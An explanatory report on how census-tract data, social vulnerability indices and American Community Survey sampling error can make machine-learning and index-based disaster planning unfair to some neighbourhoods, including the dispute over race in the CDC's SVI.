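# Fairness risks of using census-tract data in AI-assisted disaster analysis

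## Census-tract data and how they enter disaster models

Census-tract data are statistics on the people and housing in census tracts, the small areas into which the U.S. Census Bureau divides the United States. Disaster planners use them to judge where a flood, fire, storm or heat wave would harm people most. Analysts also use them in machine-learning models, programs that learn a rule from past records (such as which streets flooded or which districts lost power) and apply it to new cases. Both uses can influence who gets a levee, a rescue boat or a rebuilding grant. A neighbourhood may unfairly get too little help or be described falsely because of how someone chose, combined or interpreted its data.

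Disaster models use social data because two households in the same depth of water can fare very differently if one has savings, insurance and a car, while the other rents, has no car and reads the evacuation notice in a second language. Researchers call this difference social vulnerability, the degree to which people's social and economic circumstances make a hazard more harmful to them. Writing in the earth science magazine Eos (2021), Eric Tate and Christopher Emrich point to hurricanes Katrina and Harvey, which hit low-income and minority survivors hardest. Modellers take the vulnerable groups identified in such case studies, look for census variables that represent them, and map the result.

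### Tracts, block groups and the survey behind them

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Geography Program Glossary* defines a census tract as a small, relatively permanent subdivision of a county, generally with 1,200 to 8,000 residents and ideally 4,000. Its boundaries mostly follow streets, rivers and other visible features, and the Bureau tries to keep them stable so that one census can be compared with the next. Tract size depends on population, so a tract may cover a few city blocks or a large area of ranch land, and a flood may reach only one corner of it. Each tract contains one or more block groups, which are clusters of neighbouring blocks, generally with 600 to 3,000 residents.

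Most of the figures for these areas come from the American Community Survey (ACS), an ongoing sample survey that replaced the long questionnaire of the ten-year census in 2010. It covers income, language, disability, occupation, rent, vehicles, internet access and other things that matter in an emergency. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2020), the sample is about 3.5 million addresses a year. One year of responses is too small a sample for a small area, so the Bureau pools five years for anywhere with fewer than 65,000 residents, which includes every tract. The latest five-year data, which the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) released on January 29, cover 2020 to 2024. A tract's poverty rate therefore describes a five-year period rather than the week of a disaster, and it is published with a margin of error.

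Tracts are also convenient because they are the smallest unit for which the U.S. Census Bureau's *American Community Survey 5-Year Data (2009-2024)* offers tables with ready-made percentages. Its most detailed tables are available down to the block group.

Planners would often prefer household data, for example to check whether poor families received less disaster aid than rich ones. But federal law keeps individual ACS answers confidential, even from other government agencies. Disaster agencies, as Tate and Emrich note in Eos, also rarely collect some of the facts that an equity analysis needs, such as race. Analysts therefore apply the tract's figures to everyone who lives there. In a tract where 30% of residents are poor, a family with two salaries and a family with none are both assigned the same 30% poverty rate.

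### Three indices

Analysts can use tract indicators singly, but many start from an index that somebody has already built from them.

The oldest of the three indices in common use is the Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI), an academic method published by Susan Cutter and colleagues in 2003. Other researchers have copied it widely in the United States and abroad, and many later indices derive from it or follow its approach. A national tract map made with SoVI shows high vulnerability in the Southwest, the upper Great Plains, southern Texas and southern Appalachia, among other places.

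The federal health agencies have an index with the same name and a different abbreviation, the SVI. Its makers are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (CDC/ATSDR). As CDC/ATSDR explains, the index is meant to help public health officials and emergency response planners find the communities most likely to need support before, during and after a hazardous event. It ranks tracts on 16 indicators in four themes. The 2022 version, the latest that CDC/ATSDR lists, contains these:

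| Theme | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | Income below 150% of the poverty line; unemployment; high housing costs relative to income; no high school diploma; no health insurance |
| Household characteristics | Aged 65 or over; aged 17 or under; disability; single-parent households; limited English |
| Racial and ethnic minority status | Everyone except non-Hispanic white residents |
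| Housing type and transportation | Buildings with ten or more homes; mobile homes; crowding; no vehicle; group quarters |

The result is a percentile rank between 0 and 1. A rank of 0.85 means that 85% of tracts rank equal or lower, not that 85% of the tract's residents are vulnerable. The rank orders tracts without measuring how vulnerable each one is. It also depends on which tracts are being compared. CDC/ATSDR's *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* distinguishes a national version from state versions, so one tract can have two ranks in the same year. A tract's rank can also change because other tracts changed, which is one of the agencies' reasons for warning against comparisons between years.

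The National Risk Index (NRI), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), adds natural hazards such as floods and fires, which neither of the previous two indexes includes. *Disaster Risk* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, lists the NRI's three components: expected annual loss in dollars from 18 natural hazards, social vulnerability, and community resilience, meaning a community's capacity to prepare, cope and recover. FEMA rates both counties and tracts. Since December 2025 it has distributed the index through the Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool, which FEMA's *NRI Data Shutdown Notice* describes as a free web map where users combine layers of data.

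The social component of the NRI has kept its name, but the data behind it have changed. FEMA adopted the SVI for this component in March 2023 (FEMA, 2023) and replaced it with the Census Bureau's Community Resilience Estimates in December 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Community Resilience Estimates and Ranking Tables by Natural Hazard Risk* (2026) lists the ten topics these estimates draw on: poverty, caregivers, crowding, communication barriers, unemployment, disability, health insurance, age, vehicles and broadband. Race is not among them, although it has its own theme in the SVI. A model trained on NRI social scores from 2024 and run on scores from 2026 would therefore be using a different measurement from the one it was trained on.

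### Four routes into an analysis

Census-tract data can be used in AI-assisted disaster analysis as model inputs, as a map layer, as a measure of similarity between places, or to define the groups in an audit. Unfairness arises differently in each case.

Biswas and Nazari (2026), in *Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events*, predict power cuts in 290 Detroit-area tracts from weather records, vegetation cover, ACS figures and the SVI. Their model first estimates whether an outage will occur, then how severe it will be. Social data can also help explain gaps in the records. After Hurricane Ida in 2021, only 177 of 2,221 New York City tracts had a street-flood report to the 311 telephone line during the period used to train a flood model. In one version of that model, from *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*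 (2023), the probability of a report varies with a tract's population, socioeconomic status and racial composition, so the model can allow for flooding in tracts with no reports.

Social figures can stay outside the model as a map layer. A planner lays them over a map of hazard or damage, which may itself come from machine learning, and looks for places that score high on both. GAO reports, for instance, that Maryland's emergency management department used NRI data to find and prioritise communities with high coastal flood risk and limited access to transport. Sometimes the analyst merges the layers into one score. *Hazard-Responsive Digital Twin for Climate-Driven Urban Resilience and Equity* (2025) does this for a simulated city, weighting physical fragility together with social burden. Somebody has to choose those weights, and a different choice can move a neighbourhood up or down the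 list even if nothing there has changed.

A less obvious use of tract data is to identify similar places. *Climate Vulnerability and Community Health* (2026) used a clustering algorithm to sort tracts in Greensboro, North Carolina, into four types by 12 variables on flooding, health, housing, poverty and language. The algorithm, k-means, divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to the average of its own group. One of the Greensboro types combined the highest flood exposure with severe disadvantage, while another had the most asthma and lung disease but relatively little flood exposure. Similarity can also determine which places a model learns from. *Bridging the Urban Divide* (2026) averages tract-level ACS figures and wildfire risk over whole cities to help a model of public sentiment during disasters learn across them. Both uses assume that places with similar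 statistics are similar in whatever matters for the task, but two tracts with the same rents and poverty rate may have very different drainage.

Finally, an auditor can use tract figures to group places and check whether a model errs more in some groups than in others. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) does this for property taxation, comparing errors in home valuations across block groups by share of Black residents and by income. It also tests census figures as model inputs. Adding them improved accuracy everywhere, with slightly larger percentage gains in predominantly Black neighbourhoods, so including social data does not in itself make a model unfair. Auditors can also group places by geography. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025), which presents a flood-aid model for Bangladesh, uses the district as the sensitive attribute (the characteristic that defines the groups).

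### Two kinds of harm

A hypothetical tract of 4,000 people contains a new estate on a hill and a mobile-home park by a creek. The estate has 2,400 residents, 5% of whom are poor, and the park has 1,600, 40% of whom are poor. The poverty rate for the whole tract is 19%, which is far from the rate in either place.

When a county ranks its tracts by poverty, a tract containing both a rich and a poor neighbourhood may rank as moderately poor, though neither neighbourhood is. This is mischaracterisation, which occurs when a score or model describes an area's people or needs wrongly, whether or not anyone loses aid as a result. Mischaracterisation can also overstate need. A tract full of university students has low recorded incomes and may look as needy as a tract of poor pensioners.

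When the creek floods, the county sends its inspectors where a model trained on past insurance claims predicts the most damage. Hardly anyone in the park has flood insurance, so past floods there led to few claims. The model therefore predicts light damage in the park, and the inspectors go elsewhere. This is an example of under-service, which means that an area gets less help, or less accurate predictions, than its need warrants.

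Either harm can occur without the other. If a local church knows the park and brings food anyway, the 19% figure is still wrong, but nobody has gone hungry because of it. Better census data alone would not fix the second harm, because the county could replace the 19% with separate, accurate figures for the two block groups and still send nobody, as long as claims decide the order of visits.

### Who uses such analysis, and when

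Before a disaster, the data are used mainly by state and local officials deciding what to protect. Harris County, Texas, has begun to use social vulnerability indicators alongside flood risk when it ranks flood-control projects, and Puerto Rico has built social vulnerability into its federally funded mitigation plan. The American Red Cross uses ACS data to identify vulnerable populations before a disaster and to follow the disaster's effects during response and recovery. Researchers later use the data to check whether recovery money, such as FEMA's aid to individuals and the housing department's block grants, reaches the people who most need it.

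These are mostly uses of indicators and maps. The Detroit and New York models are research work, and not every county emergency office runs anything similar. Many offices struggle with the simpler tools. Members of the International Association of Emergency Managers told GAO that many communities lack the capacity to absorb FEMA's material on the NRI, or the expertise to apply the results. An index that provides a number for every tract is attractive in these communities, where nobody has time to examine how the number was calculated.

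Soden, Wagenaar and colleagues (2019), practitioners and researchers in disaster risk management, warned in *Taking Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Seriously in Machine Learning* that machine-learning models trained on biased data could perpetuate and worsen social inequalities, and that growing complexity shut out the public and left less room for expert judgement. They were extrapolating from fields such as criminal justice and facial recognition, and they called for detailed case studies in their own field.

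They also thought that much of the problem predated machine learning, because disaster managers had long used property values to decide what to protect and had neglected areas with poor data. Tate and Emrich describe an example in Eos. After the 2008 flood in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, cost-benefit criteria supported new defences for the business district on the east bank of the river but not for workforce housing and vulnerable residents on the west bank. A model trained on decisions like that one gets no information about objections to them.

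The work goes roughly in this order. An analyst chooses the indicators, checks them for survey error and, if the project needs one, builds an index. The next steps are choosing a target, which is the recorded outcome the model will learn to predict, and training the model. An audit then tests the model for unfair errors, and finally someone has to decide how the scores will be used.

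## Choosing the indicators: income, race, language, housing and occupation

An indicator stands in for something that nobody has measured. The ACS has no question about a household's savings, the strength of its roof or its landlord's willingness to repair a flooded flat, so analysts use income, housing type and renting instead and assume a connection. That connection may hold in a hurricane but not in a heat wave, or in one county but not in the next.

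The two social vulnerability indices differ in how their indicators were chosen, and they overlap only in part. For SoVI, the academic index, *Social Vulnerability to Environmental Hazards*, by Cutter, Boruff and Shirley, starts with 42 variables for US counties. It condenses these into 11 factors by factor analysis, a technique that finds variables which rise and fall together. It then adds the factors, which capture about 76% of the variation among counties, into one score. CDC/ATSDR instead picked the 16 indicators of the SVI one by one.

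| | SVI, 2022 edition | SoVI, original version |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Income below 150% of the poverty line; high housing costs relative to income | Income per person; poverty; share of high-earning households |
| Language | Speaks English less than well | None (later versions added limited English) |
| Housing | Large buildings; mobile homes; crowding; group quarters | Renting; mobile homes; home values; rents; housing density |
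| Occupation | None (unemployment only) | Service jobs; farming, fishing, mining and similar work; unemployment |
| Race and ethnicity | One share for everyone except non-Hispanic white residents | Separate shares for Black, Hispanic, Native American and Asian residents |

An analyst who switches from the original SoVI to the SVI therefore gains language but loses renting and occupation.

### Income

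Income is a proxy for the money a household can draw on in an emergency. Evacuating before a hurricane means paying for petrol and several nights in a motel, and returning can mean paying for repairs before any aid arrives. A family without savings may stay in the storm's path, or move back into a mouldy house because it cannot afford another.

Income is not the same as savings, though. A retired couple with a small pension may own their house outright, while a nurse with three times their income has debts and no savings. Richer households also have more to lose in dollars, so high income may indicate more insured damage, while low income indicates people who will still be living with relatives a year later.

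The Census Bureau applies the same poverty thresholds across the country, although an income just above the line goes much further in rural Mississippi than in San Francisco. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) recommends that toolmakers consider measures of economic burden beyond the federal poverty level. CDC/ATSDR had already made two such changes in the 2020 edition of its Social Vulnerability Index, when it raised the income cut-off from the poverty line to 150% of it and added a housing-cost indicator. But that indicator counts only households with incomes below $75,000, so it misses a San Francisco family that earns $80,000 and spends half of it on rent.

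Sometimes an indicator is ranked in the wrong direction by accident. CDC/ATSDR disclosed that its dataset for the year 2000 had ranked income backwards, which also distorted the overall ranking. The wrong values stayed online from October 2022 until January 15, 2026. A researcher tracing how vulnerability has changed since 2000 might well have used them, though few planners would use figures that old to place a shelter. Checking whether the poorest tracts also ranked as vulnerable on income would have revealed the mistake.

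### Language

Limited English is a proxy for poor access to warnings and, later, to aid. In 1987 a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, a largely Spanish-speaking town where many residents were following Spanish-language broadcasts that carried no clear warning. After a disaster, a language barrier can also stop a family from completing an aid application or appealing a refusal.

A language indicator should measure the gap between the languages residents understand and the languages officials use. The SVI indicator counts everyone aged five or over who speaks English less than well, but it doesn't account for their first language or the languages officials use. A tract where 300 of these residents speak Spanish gets the same count as one where 300 speak Vietnamese, even though a county that sends alerts in English and Spanish reaches only the first group.

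In Puerto Rico, limited English is a poor measure of access to warnings, because Spanish is the everyday language and local officials issue warnings in it. CDC/ATSDR still ranks the island's tracts against one another on the same 16 indicators it uses for the states, so a tract where few people speak English ranks as more vulnerable. Limited English may still make federal paperwork harder, but that is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence.

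Language has also moved within the index. Through the 2018 edition it shared a theme with minority status, and since 2020 it has been part of the household characteristics theme. An analyst who trains a model on the third theme of the 2018 edition and then applies it to the third theme of the 2022 edition drops language without noticing.

### Housing

Housing indicators are proxies for a building's quality and the resident's control over it. Strong wind can overturn a poorly anchored mobile home. A renter in a sound house depends on the owner, who alone can raise the boiler above flood level and may decide to sell after a flood. SoVI includes renting but the SVI does not, so a tract of rented family houses can look as secure on the SVI's housing indicators as a tract of owner-occupied ones.

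In the SVI, a large share of homes in buildings of ten or more units counts as a sign of vulnerability, whatever the hazard. A tenth-floor flat stays dry in a river flood, but its residents may be trapped there during a long power cut, as older and disabled residents of New York's public housing towers were when the lifts stopped after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The indicator also does not distinguish a neglected block from a luxury tower with its own generator.

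The group quarters indicator has a similar problem because it combines nursing homes, prisons and student halls. In an evacuation, a nursing home needs ambulances and a prison needs a plan for moving prisoners under guard, while most students need only a bus. Lacking a vehicle, which the SVI places in the same theme, matters more in some locations than others. A household without a car in Manhattan can take the subway, but one in rural Louisiana may have no way to leave.

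The 2020 edition also contained an error for eight weeks in late 2022. It used the number of households with high housing costs instead of the percentage. This would tend to make tracts with many households look needier than tracts with few, regardless of the percentage with high costs.

### Occupation

Occupation is used as an indicator of how easily a disaster can disrupt a person's livelihood. A restaurant cook on hourly pay loses wages from the day a hurricane closes the restaurant, while an accountant with a laptop may lose none. A fisherman can lose both his boat and the season's income. The original SoVI measures this insecurity through the shares of people in service jobs and in industries such as farming, fishing and mining.

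The SVI includes unemployment but not occupation. Unemployment is a poor substitute because it leaves out workers, such as cooks, who had jobs before the storm and could lose wages because of it. People who were already unemployed are short of money but have no wages to lose. The Community Resilience Estimates in FEMA's NRI also include unemployment but not occupation, so analysts who want occupation have to add it from the ACS, as some researchers do when they train models.

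Adding occupation data requires care because the Census Bureau's "service occupations" include police officers and firefighters, whose public salaries continue through a disaster, as well as cooks, cleaners and home carers. A suburb where many police officers live could therefore look economically fragile. Demand for some kinds of work rises after a disaster, as it did for builders on the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina. The share of people who work outdoors may be the useful figure for a heat wave, and the share who work in hotels and restaurants may be the useful one for a hurricane on a resort coast.

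### Race and ethnicity

Race is included as a proxy for the effects of discrimination. For much of the twentieth century, lenders and local governments kept many Black families out of well-served neighbourhoods, which left their descendants with less wealth and often with worse drainage. Discrimination by lenders or landlords today can also slow a family's recovery. Two households with equal incomes may therefore have different resources when a flood comes, but an index based only on income would rate them the same.

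The SVI's single minority share is a crude measure of this, because an affluent suburb of Asian American engineers and a poor Black neighbourhood can score the same. SoVI treats the groups separately. The SVI's data files also contain separate figures for each group, but CDC/ATSDR does not use them in the ranking.

A tract's minority share in the SVI can change even if its residents stay the same. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the share of Americans identifying with two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the rise to changes in how it asked the question and coded the answers. If the Bureau once recorded a non-Hispanic resident as white and now records them as multiracial, the SVI now counts that resident as a minority.

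### Whether an index should include race

The National Academies committee concluded that explicit measures of race and racism would make a screening tool better reflect people's experience. It presented this as a finding about accuracy, not as advice to change the law. It argued that discrimination is one of the causes of disadvantage, so a tool that omits discrimination leaves out part of what it is meant to measure.

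In 2022 the White House introduced the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, which marked census tracts as disadvantaged so that agencies could direct 40% of the benefits of certain investments to them. The tool used income and environmental burdens but not race, because officials wanted it to survive a court challenge. They hoped the other measures would identify most of the places that race would have. *Excluding race in federal climate justice tool may worsen disparities* (Costley, 2023) reported an analysis that cast doubt on this. The committee suggested comparing the tracts the tool selects with data on race to see who is left out. The tool ended after President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

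There are also non-legal reasons to leave race out. If poverty, language and crowding already reflect most of the effect of discrimination, adding race counts that effect twice. Officials also cannot tell from a tract's minority share what help to send, whereas if they know that many households lack cars, they can send buses.

On December 15, 2025, the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, a conservative legal group, wrote to the health secretary and the acting head of the CDC. In its letter, *CDC's Social Vulnerability Index Being Used to Support and Expand DEI Policies* (2025), the group asked the agency to remove race from the SVI at once. (DEI is short for diversity, equity and inclusion.) It argued that the index rests on the stereotype that all non-white people are vulnerable, and that race is at best a proxy for hardships the other indicators already measure. It cited two Supreme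 Court decisions against racial preferences in education, from 2007 and 2023. It added that states and counties must obey Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids them to discriminate by race, because they receive federal money.

The institute's main example is a closed swimming pool in Hales Corners, a village in Milwaukee County that is 90% white. The pool needs about $600,000 in repairs. The county ranks its parks by an equity index in which the SVI makes up 70% of the score. Hales Corners has an SVI score of 0.33, and its park ranks 128th of 153. The institute blames the pool's expected closure on the residents being "too white". Its other examples include drinking-water projects in Connecticut, broadband grants in Cook County, Illinois, street safety in Boston, and a grant programme in California, which is the only example that concerns disasters.

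Race counts for less in the SVI than the institute claims. The institute describes the index as relying heavily on race because minority status is one of its four themes. But CDC/ATSDR calculates the overall rank by adding a tract's percentile ranks on all 16 indicators, and minority status is only one of them. Suppose two tracts have identical ranks on the other 15 indicators, totaling 7.5, but their ranks for minority share are 0.1 and 0.9. Their totals are then 7.6 and 8.4 out of a possible 16. That difference can move the second tract past many others, because totals cluster in the middle, but it cannot make a prosperous tract one of the most vulnerable. In Milwaukee's index, the SVI's race indicator has a nominal weight of about 4% (one-sixteenth of 70%).

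The institute also does not show that race determined what happened to the pool. To test this, someone would have to subtract the race theme from each tract's total, rank the tracts again and check the new rank of Hales Corners. CDC/ATSDR publishes the figures needed for this. In its FAQs, it also encourages users to adjust the weights to reflect local knowledge, so a county could give race a weight of zero without waiting for the agency.

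These replies don't answer the legal argument, because a small racial preference is still a racial preference. The best answer comes from the 2007 case, which was about assigning pupils to schools by race. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided it, distinguished between labelling individual pupils by race and drawing school zones with neighbourhood demographics in mind, and thought the zoning unlikely to need the strictest review. The SVI also deals with areas rather than individuals. An opponent can respond that a formula that gives an area more money as its minority share rises goes well beyond keeping demographics in mind, and that the Court has since become stricter. The institute cites no ruling on the use of race in a vulnerability index. It is legally safer for a government to use race to check who received aid than to decide who gets it.

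The Milwaukee case does expose a largely non-legal weakness, which is that CDC/ATSDR chose its indicators for emergencies. Even if evidence links race or mobile homes to harm in a hurricane, it does not show which swimming pool to repair.

### What has happened since the letter

California's housing department told Fox News that the complaint concerned a 2023 plan, which it had since amended, and that federal housing rules had required it to use the SVI at the time. CDC does not appear to have replied publicly. A week after the letter, The Federalist (2025) complained that the agency had still not acted, and City Journal has called for removing the whole index. According to the data company mySidewalk, the administration had already taken the SVI offline in early 2025, but a court order restored it.

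As of August 2026, CDC/ATSDR had announced no change on race, and the race theme was still in the index. The agency is scheduled to update the index every two years, and the latest edition dates from May 2024, so it will soon have to decide whether to keep the theme. FEMA switched from the SVI to the Community Resilience Estimates, which do not include race, in the same month as the letter.

The dispute has spread from the indices to the data. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the ten-year census, arguing in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that the count should be "colorblind". Contreras reports that the proposal had drawn more than 100,000 public comments by early November, and that 86% of the 52,424 comments in one analysis opposed the overall proposal, though commenters are not a representative sample.

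The Bureau could still ask about race in the ACS, so the SVI would not lose its indicator directly. But the Bureau adjusts ACS results to match population estimates by race, which start from the ten-year count. Separately, the Commerce Department has restricted the Bureau's use of methods that protect individuals' privacy by slightly altering published figures. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the Bureau may publish less as a result.

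Even people who want race kept out of indices need population figures by race and ethnicity, because without them no one could test whether a race-free index passes over Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives an example from health. In 2023 heart disease killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 white Americans, but the death rate was 21% higher for Black Americans, which can be calculated only if the size of each group is known. An analyst can likewise learn little from a count of aid payments by race without knowing who lives in the area.

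### People whom the indicators miss

All five kinds of indicator describe some groups badly, including undocumented residents. The ACS has a question on citizenship but none on legal status, so no tract table includes a count of them. Legal status matters after a disaster because FEMA's cash aid is open only to households with a citizen or a non-citizen in certain legal categories. Limited English is a poor proxy for legal status, since some citizens speak only Spanish and some undocumented residents speak fluent English.

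The proposed census rule could make this group harder to identify in census data. The Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026) explains that the rule would exclude non-citizens without a green card from the count used to divide seats in Congress. The Latino civil rights group MALDEF (2026), which opposes the rule, predicts a larger undercount of Latinos in general. The Bureau already has trouble reaching people in vulnerable places. Nearly four in ten tracts with high vulnerability or low resilience also have many hard-to-survey residents, according to Newsroom America's *Nearly 4 in 10 Socially Vulnerable Census Tracts Also Hard to Survey* (2026).

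The Bureau draws ACS households from a list of addresses, and the survey leaves out people who sleep outdoors. Rent, crowding and vehicle figures describe households, so they don't include people camping beneath a bridge, even if the camp is the first place to flood. The group-quarters figure includes residents of some shelters but doesn't distinguish them from students and prisoners.

Seasonal workers live in a tract for only part of the year. The ACS generally counts people where they are staying if they stay for more than two months, and its tract figures combine five years of data from harvests and off-seasons. A fire in September may therefore threaten far more farmworkers than the figures show. Under the proposed rule, the ten-year census would assign people to the place where they spent most of the period from January 3 to April 1. In Hands Off Our Census' *The proposal* (2026), census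 specialists expect this to shift people with more than one home towards their winter locations. If so, places that fill up in summer would appear to have even fewer residents.

CDC/ATSDR publishes SVI data for tribal census tracts, which the Census Bureau draws separately from ordinary tracts, but does not rank them, citing their geographic separation and cultural diversity. Their residents also live in ordinary tracts, which are ranked but may combine a reservation with the towns around it. A planner who sorts by rank will see either no rank for a tribal area or a blended one. Analysis of these communities' disaster losses is recent. The Urban Institute described Nguyen (2026), in *Disaster Risk, Recovery, and Resilience in Indigenous Communities*, as the first of its kind to quantify damage, risk and federal funding together. The SVI also omits Guam, American Samoa, the US Virgin Islands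 and the Northern Mariana Islands, all exposed to tropical storms, because the ACS does not cover them.

Local sources can sometimes fill gaps in census-tract data. Outreach workers know where homeless people sleep, growers know when seasonal pickers arrive, and a tribal emergency office may have its own list of elders who need help.

### How to justify an indicator

The analyst should first define what the index or model is supposed to measure. This is less obvious than it sounds, since Burton, Rufat and Tate (2018), in *Social Vulnerability*, note that researchers have agreed on few definitions of vulnerability. "Households that will need help to evacuate" is specific enough to test, and "vulnerable communities" is not. Then, for each indicator:

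1. State the mechanism, in a sentence that starts with the indicator and ends with the harm.
2. State the expected direction for this hazard and this stage of the disaster, before looking at the results.
3. Give the evidence, preferably from the same hazard and a similar place, and ask residents whether it matches their experience.

The National Academies committee recommends publishing the reasons for such choices as well, so that outsiders can challenge them. For a county planning hurricane evacuations, the record might look like this:

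| Indicator | Mechanism | Expected direction | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle | Residents cannot leave without a lift or a bus | More need | Past requests for evacuation transport; bus routes |
| Limited English | Residents do not understand the order to leave | More need, unless alerts go out in their language | Languages spoken locally; languages of past alerts |
| Ten or more homes in a building | Upper floors stay dry, but lifts fail in a power cut | Unclear | Building heights; backup power; residents' ages |
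| Minority share | Past neglect makes residents distrust official orders | More need, if the distrust exists locally | Local surveys; evacuation rates in earlier storms |

The third row shows an indicator that the county should not use yet. Because it has no expected direction, it would add points to some tracts for reasons nobody could explain to residents. The county could replace it with a count of older residents in tall buildings without generators, which would take a few weeks of phone calls to compile.

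## Checking the tract figures for error

A well-chosen indicator can still have the wrong value in a particular tract. The survey may have reached too few households there, the census may have missed people, or the data may be out of date. These errors affect some kinds of neighbourhood more than others, so they can make an analysis unfair as well as inaccurate.

### Sampling error

The ACS surveys a sample of households, and a different sample would have given slightly different figures. The Bureau selects about 3.5 million addresses each year, of which about 1.98 million produce a usable response, according to *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024). *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites research by Spielman and colleagues, which found that the average tract had about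 135 completed interviews over the five years from 2007 to 2011, compared with about 280 homes in the long census questionnaire of 2000. Its margins of error were about 75% larger than in 2000. With 135 interviews, an estimate that 5% of a tract's households have no car would be based on about seven interviews with carless households.

Figures for small subgroups are less reliable. *Reducing Uncertainty in the American Community Survey through Data-Driven Regionalization* (Spielman and Folch, 2015) reports that in over 72% of tracts, the margin of error for the number of poor children under five is larger than the estimate.

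Dividing the margin of error by 1.645 gives the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another. An analyst can use the standard error to work out the chance that a tract is on the wrong side of a cut-off.

Suppose a county will fund cooling centres in tracts where more than 25% of residents are poor. Tract A has an estimated poverty rate of 20%, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points, so its standard error is 8/1.645 = 4.9 points. The cut-off is 5 points, or 1.03 standard errors, above the estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 15% chance that the true rate exceeds 25%. Tract B has an estimate of 27% and the same margin of error. This estimate is 0.41 standard errors above the cut-off, so there is about a 34% chance that the tract's true rate is below 25%.

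The county would fund B and not A, but the 7-point difference between their survey estimates is not statistically significant at the 90% confidence level. The margin of error for that difference is the square root of 8² + 8², or 11.3 points. B still has about an 85% chance of being the poorer tract, if nothing is known about the two beyond the survey.

Wide margins of error are especially harmful to tracts that really are poor. If a tract has a true poverty rate of 30% and a margin of 5 points, there is a 5% chance that its estimate will fall below the 25% cut-off. With a margin of 12 points, the chance is about 25%, so an equally poor tract is about five times as likely to miss out on the money.

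### Whether poor and minority tracts have larger errors

In *Spatial Variation in the Quality of American Community Survey Estimates*, Folch, Arribas-Bel and colleagues studied tract estimates of median household income for 2006–2010 and found that they were generally more uncertain in lower-income areas.

The answer varies for other indicators. Donegan, Chun and Griffith (2021), in *Modeling Community Health with Areal Data*, compared three ACS figures across the 296 tracts of Milwaukee County, Wisconsin. In the table, a value of 1 represents the typical error in majority-white tracts.

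| ACS figure | Majority-white tracts | Majority-Black tracts | Majority-Hispanic tracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income (error as a share of the estimate) | 1 | 1.63 | 1.38 |
| Share with health insurance | 1 | 1.5 | 2.39 |
| Share with a college degree | 1 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The college figures show the opposite pattern because the sampling error of a percentage is largest near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. With 135 simple random interviews, the standard error is 4.3 points if the true share is 50% but only 1.9 points if it is 5%. Few adults in Milwaukee's majority-Black and majority-Hispanic tracts have degrees, so the survey measures that share quite precisely.

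Part of the reliability gap in the income figures also comes from measuring error as a percentage of income. An error of $4,000 is 10% of a $40,000 income and 5% of an $80,000 one, so a poorer tract's figure looks less reliable even when the dollar error is the same. The insurance figures don't have this problem, and they show a large gap.

Statistics for small groups also have larger errors. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations* simulated a 1% sample of Nebraska's population and found larger errors for Native American, Black and Asian residents than for white residents, although the error for the whole population stayed within its target. To compensate, the Bureau samples more heavily in blocks where it expects few responses, and in some largely Indigenous communities it follows up in person with every household that does not reply. The gaps in Milwaukee remained despite these efforts.

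Two studies appear to disagree about whether data are less certain where overall vulnerability is higher. Feldmeyer, Folch and Tate (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Sampling Error in Composite Index Construction*, conclude that the communities most affected by social vulnerability often have the most uncertain data. Saba and Ash (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index*, found that scores in the southeastern states were proportionally more stable in the more vulnerable tracts. But Saba and Ash divided each score's variation by its average, which makes high scores look stable almost automatically. A change of 0.05 is half of a score of 0.1 but only about 6% of a score of 0.9. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the data on vulnerable people are good.

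Their comparison of rural and urban tracts is more useful. They measured how often each tract changed category when they allowed for survey error, on a scale that starts at 0 (never) and approaches 1 (constantly). Rural tracts averaged 0.42 and urban tracts 0.33. The least stable places included eastern Kentucky, the Blue Ridge Mountains of North Carolina and parts of the Gulf Coast, where floods and hurricanes are common.

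### How survey error changes a ranking

An SVI rank combines 16 survey estimates, and CDC/ATSDR publishes it without a margin of error. To see how far the ranks could move, Saba and Ash ran a Monte Carlo simulation on the 2022 SVI data for 17,113 tracts in eight southeastern states. For each indicator in each tract, they drew a random value within its margin of error, then ranked all the tracts again. They repeated this 10,000 times.

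Only 58% of the 1,709 tracts that the official index placed in the region's most vulnerable tenth also fell there in the simulation. The figure was 68% for the top fifth and about 40% for the middle three-fifths. A county that gives priority to the top tenth may therefore be choosing many of its tracts partly by chance.

The true effect of survey error is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Saba and Ash added up a tract's ranks on the four themes instead of the 16 indicators, so minority status counts for a quarter of their index but only a sixteenth of the official one. Some tracts will have changed rank because of this difference rather than survey error. That may be why a few tracts in the official top fifth had almost no chance of being there in the simulation.

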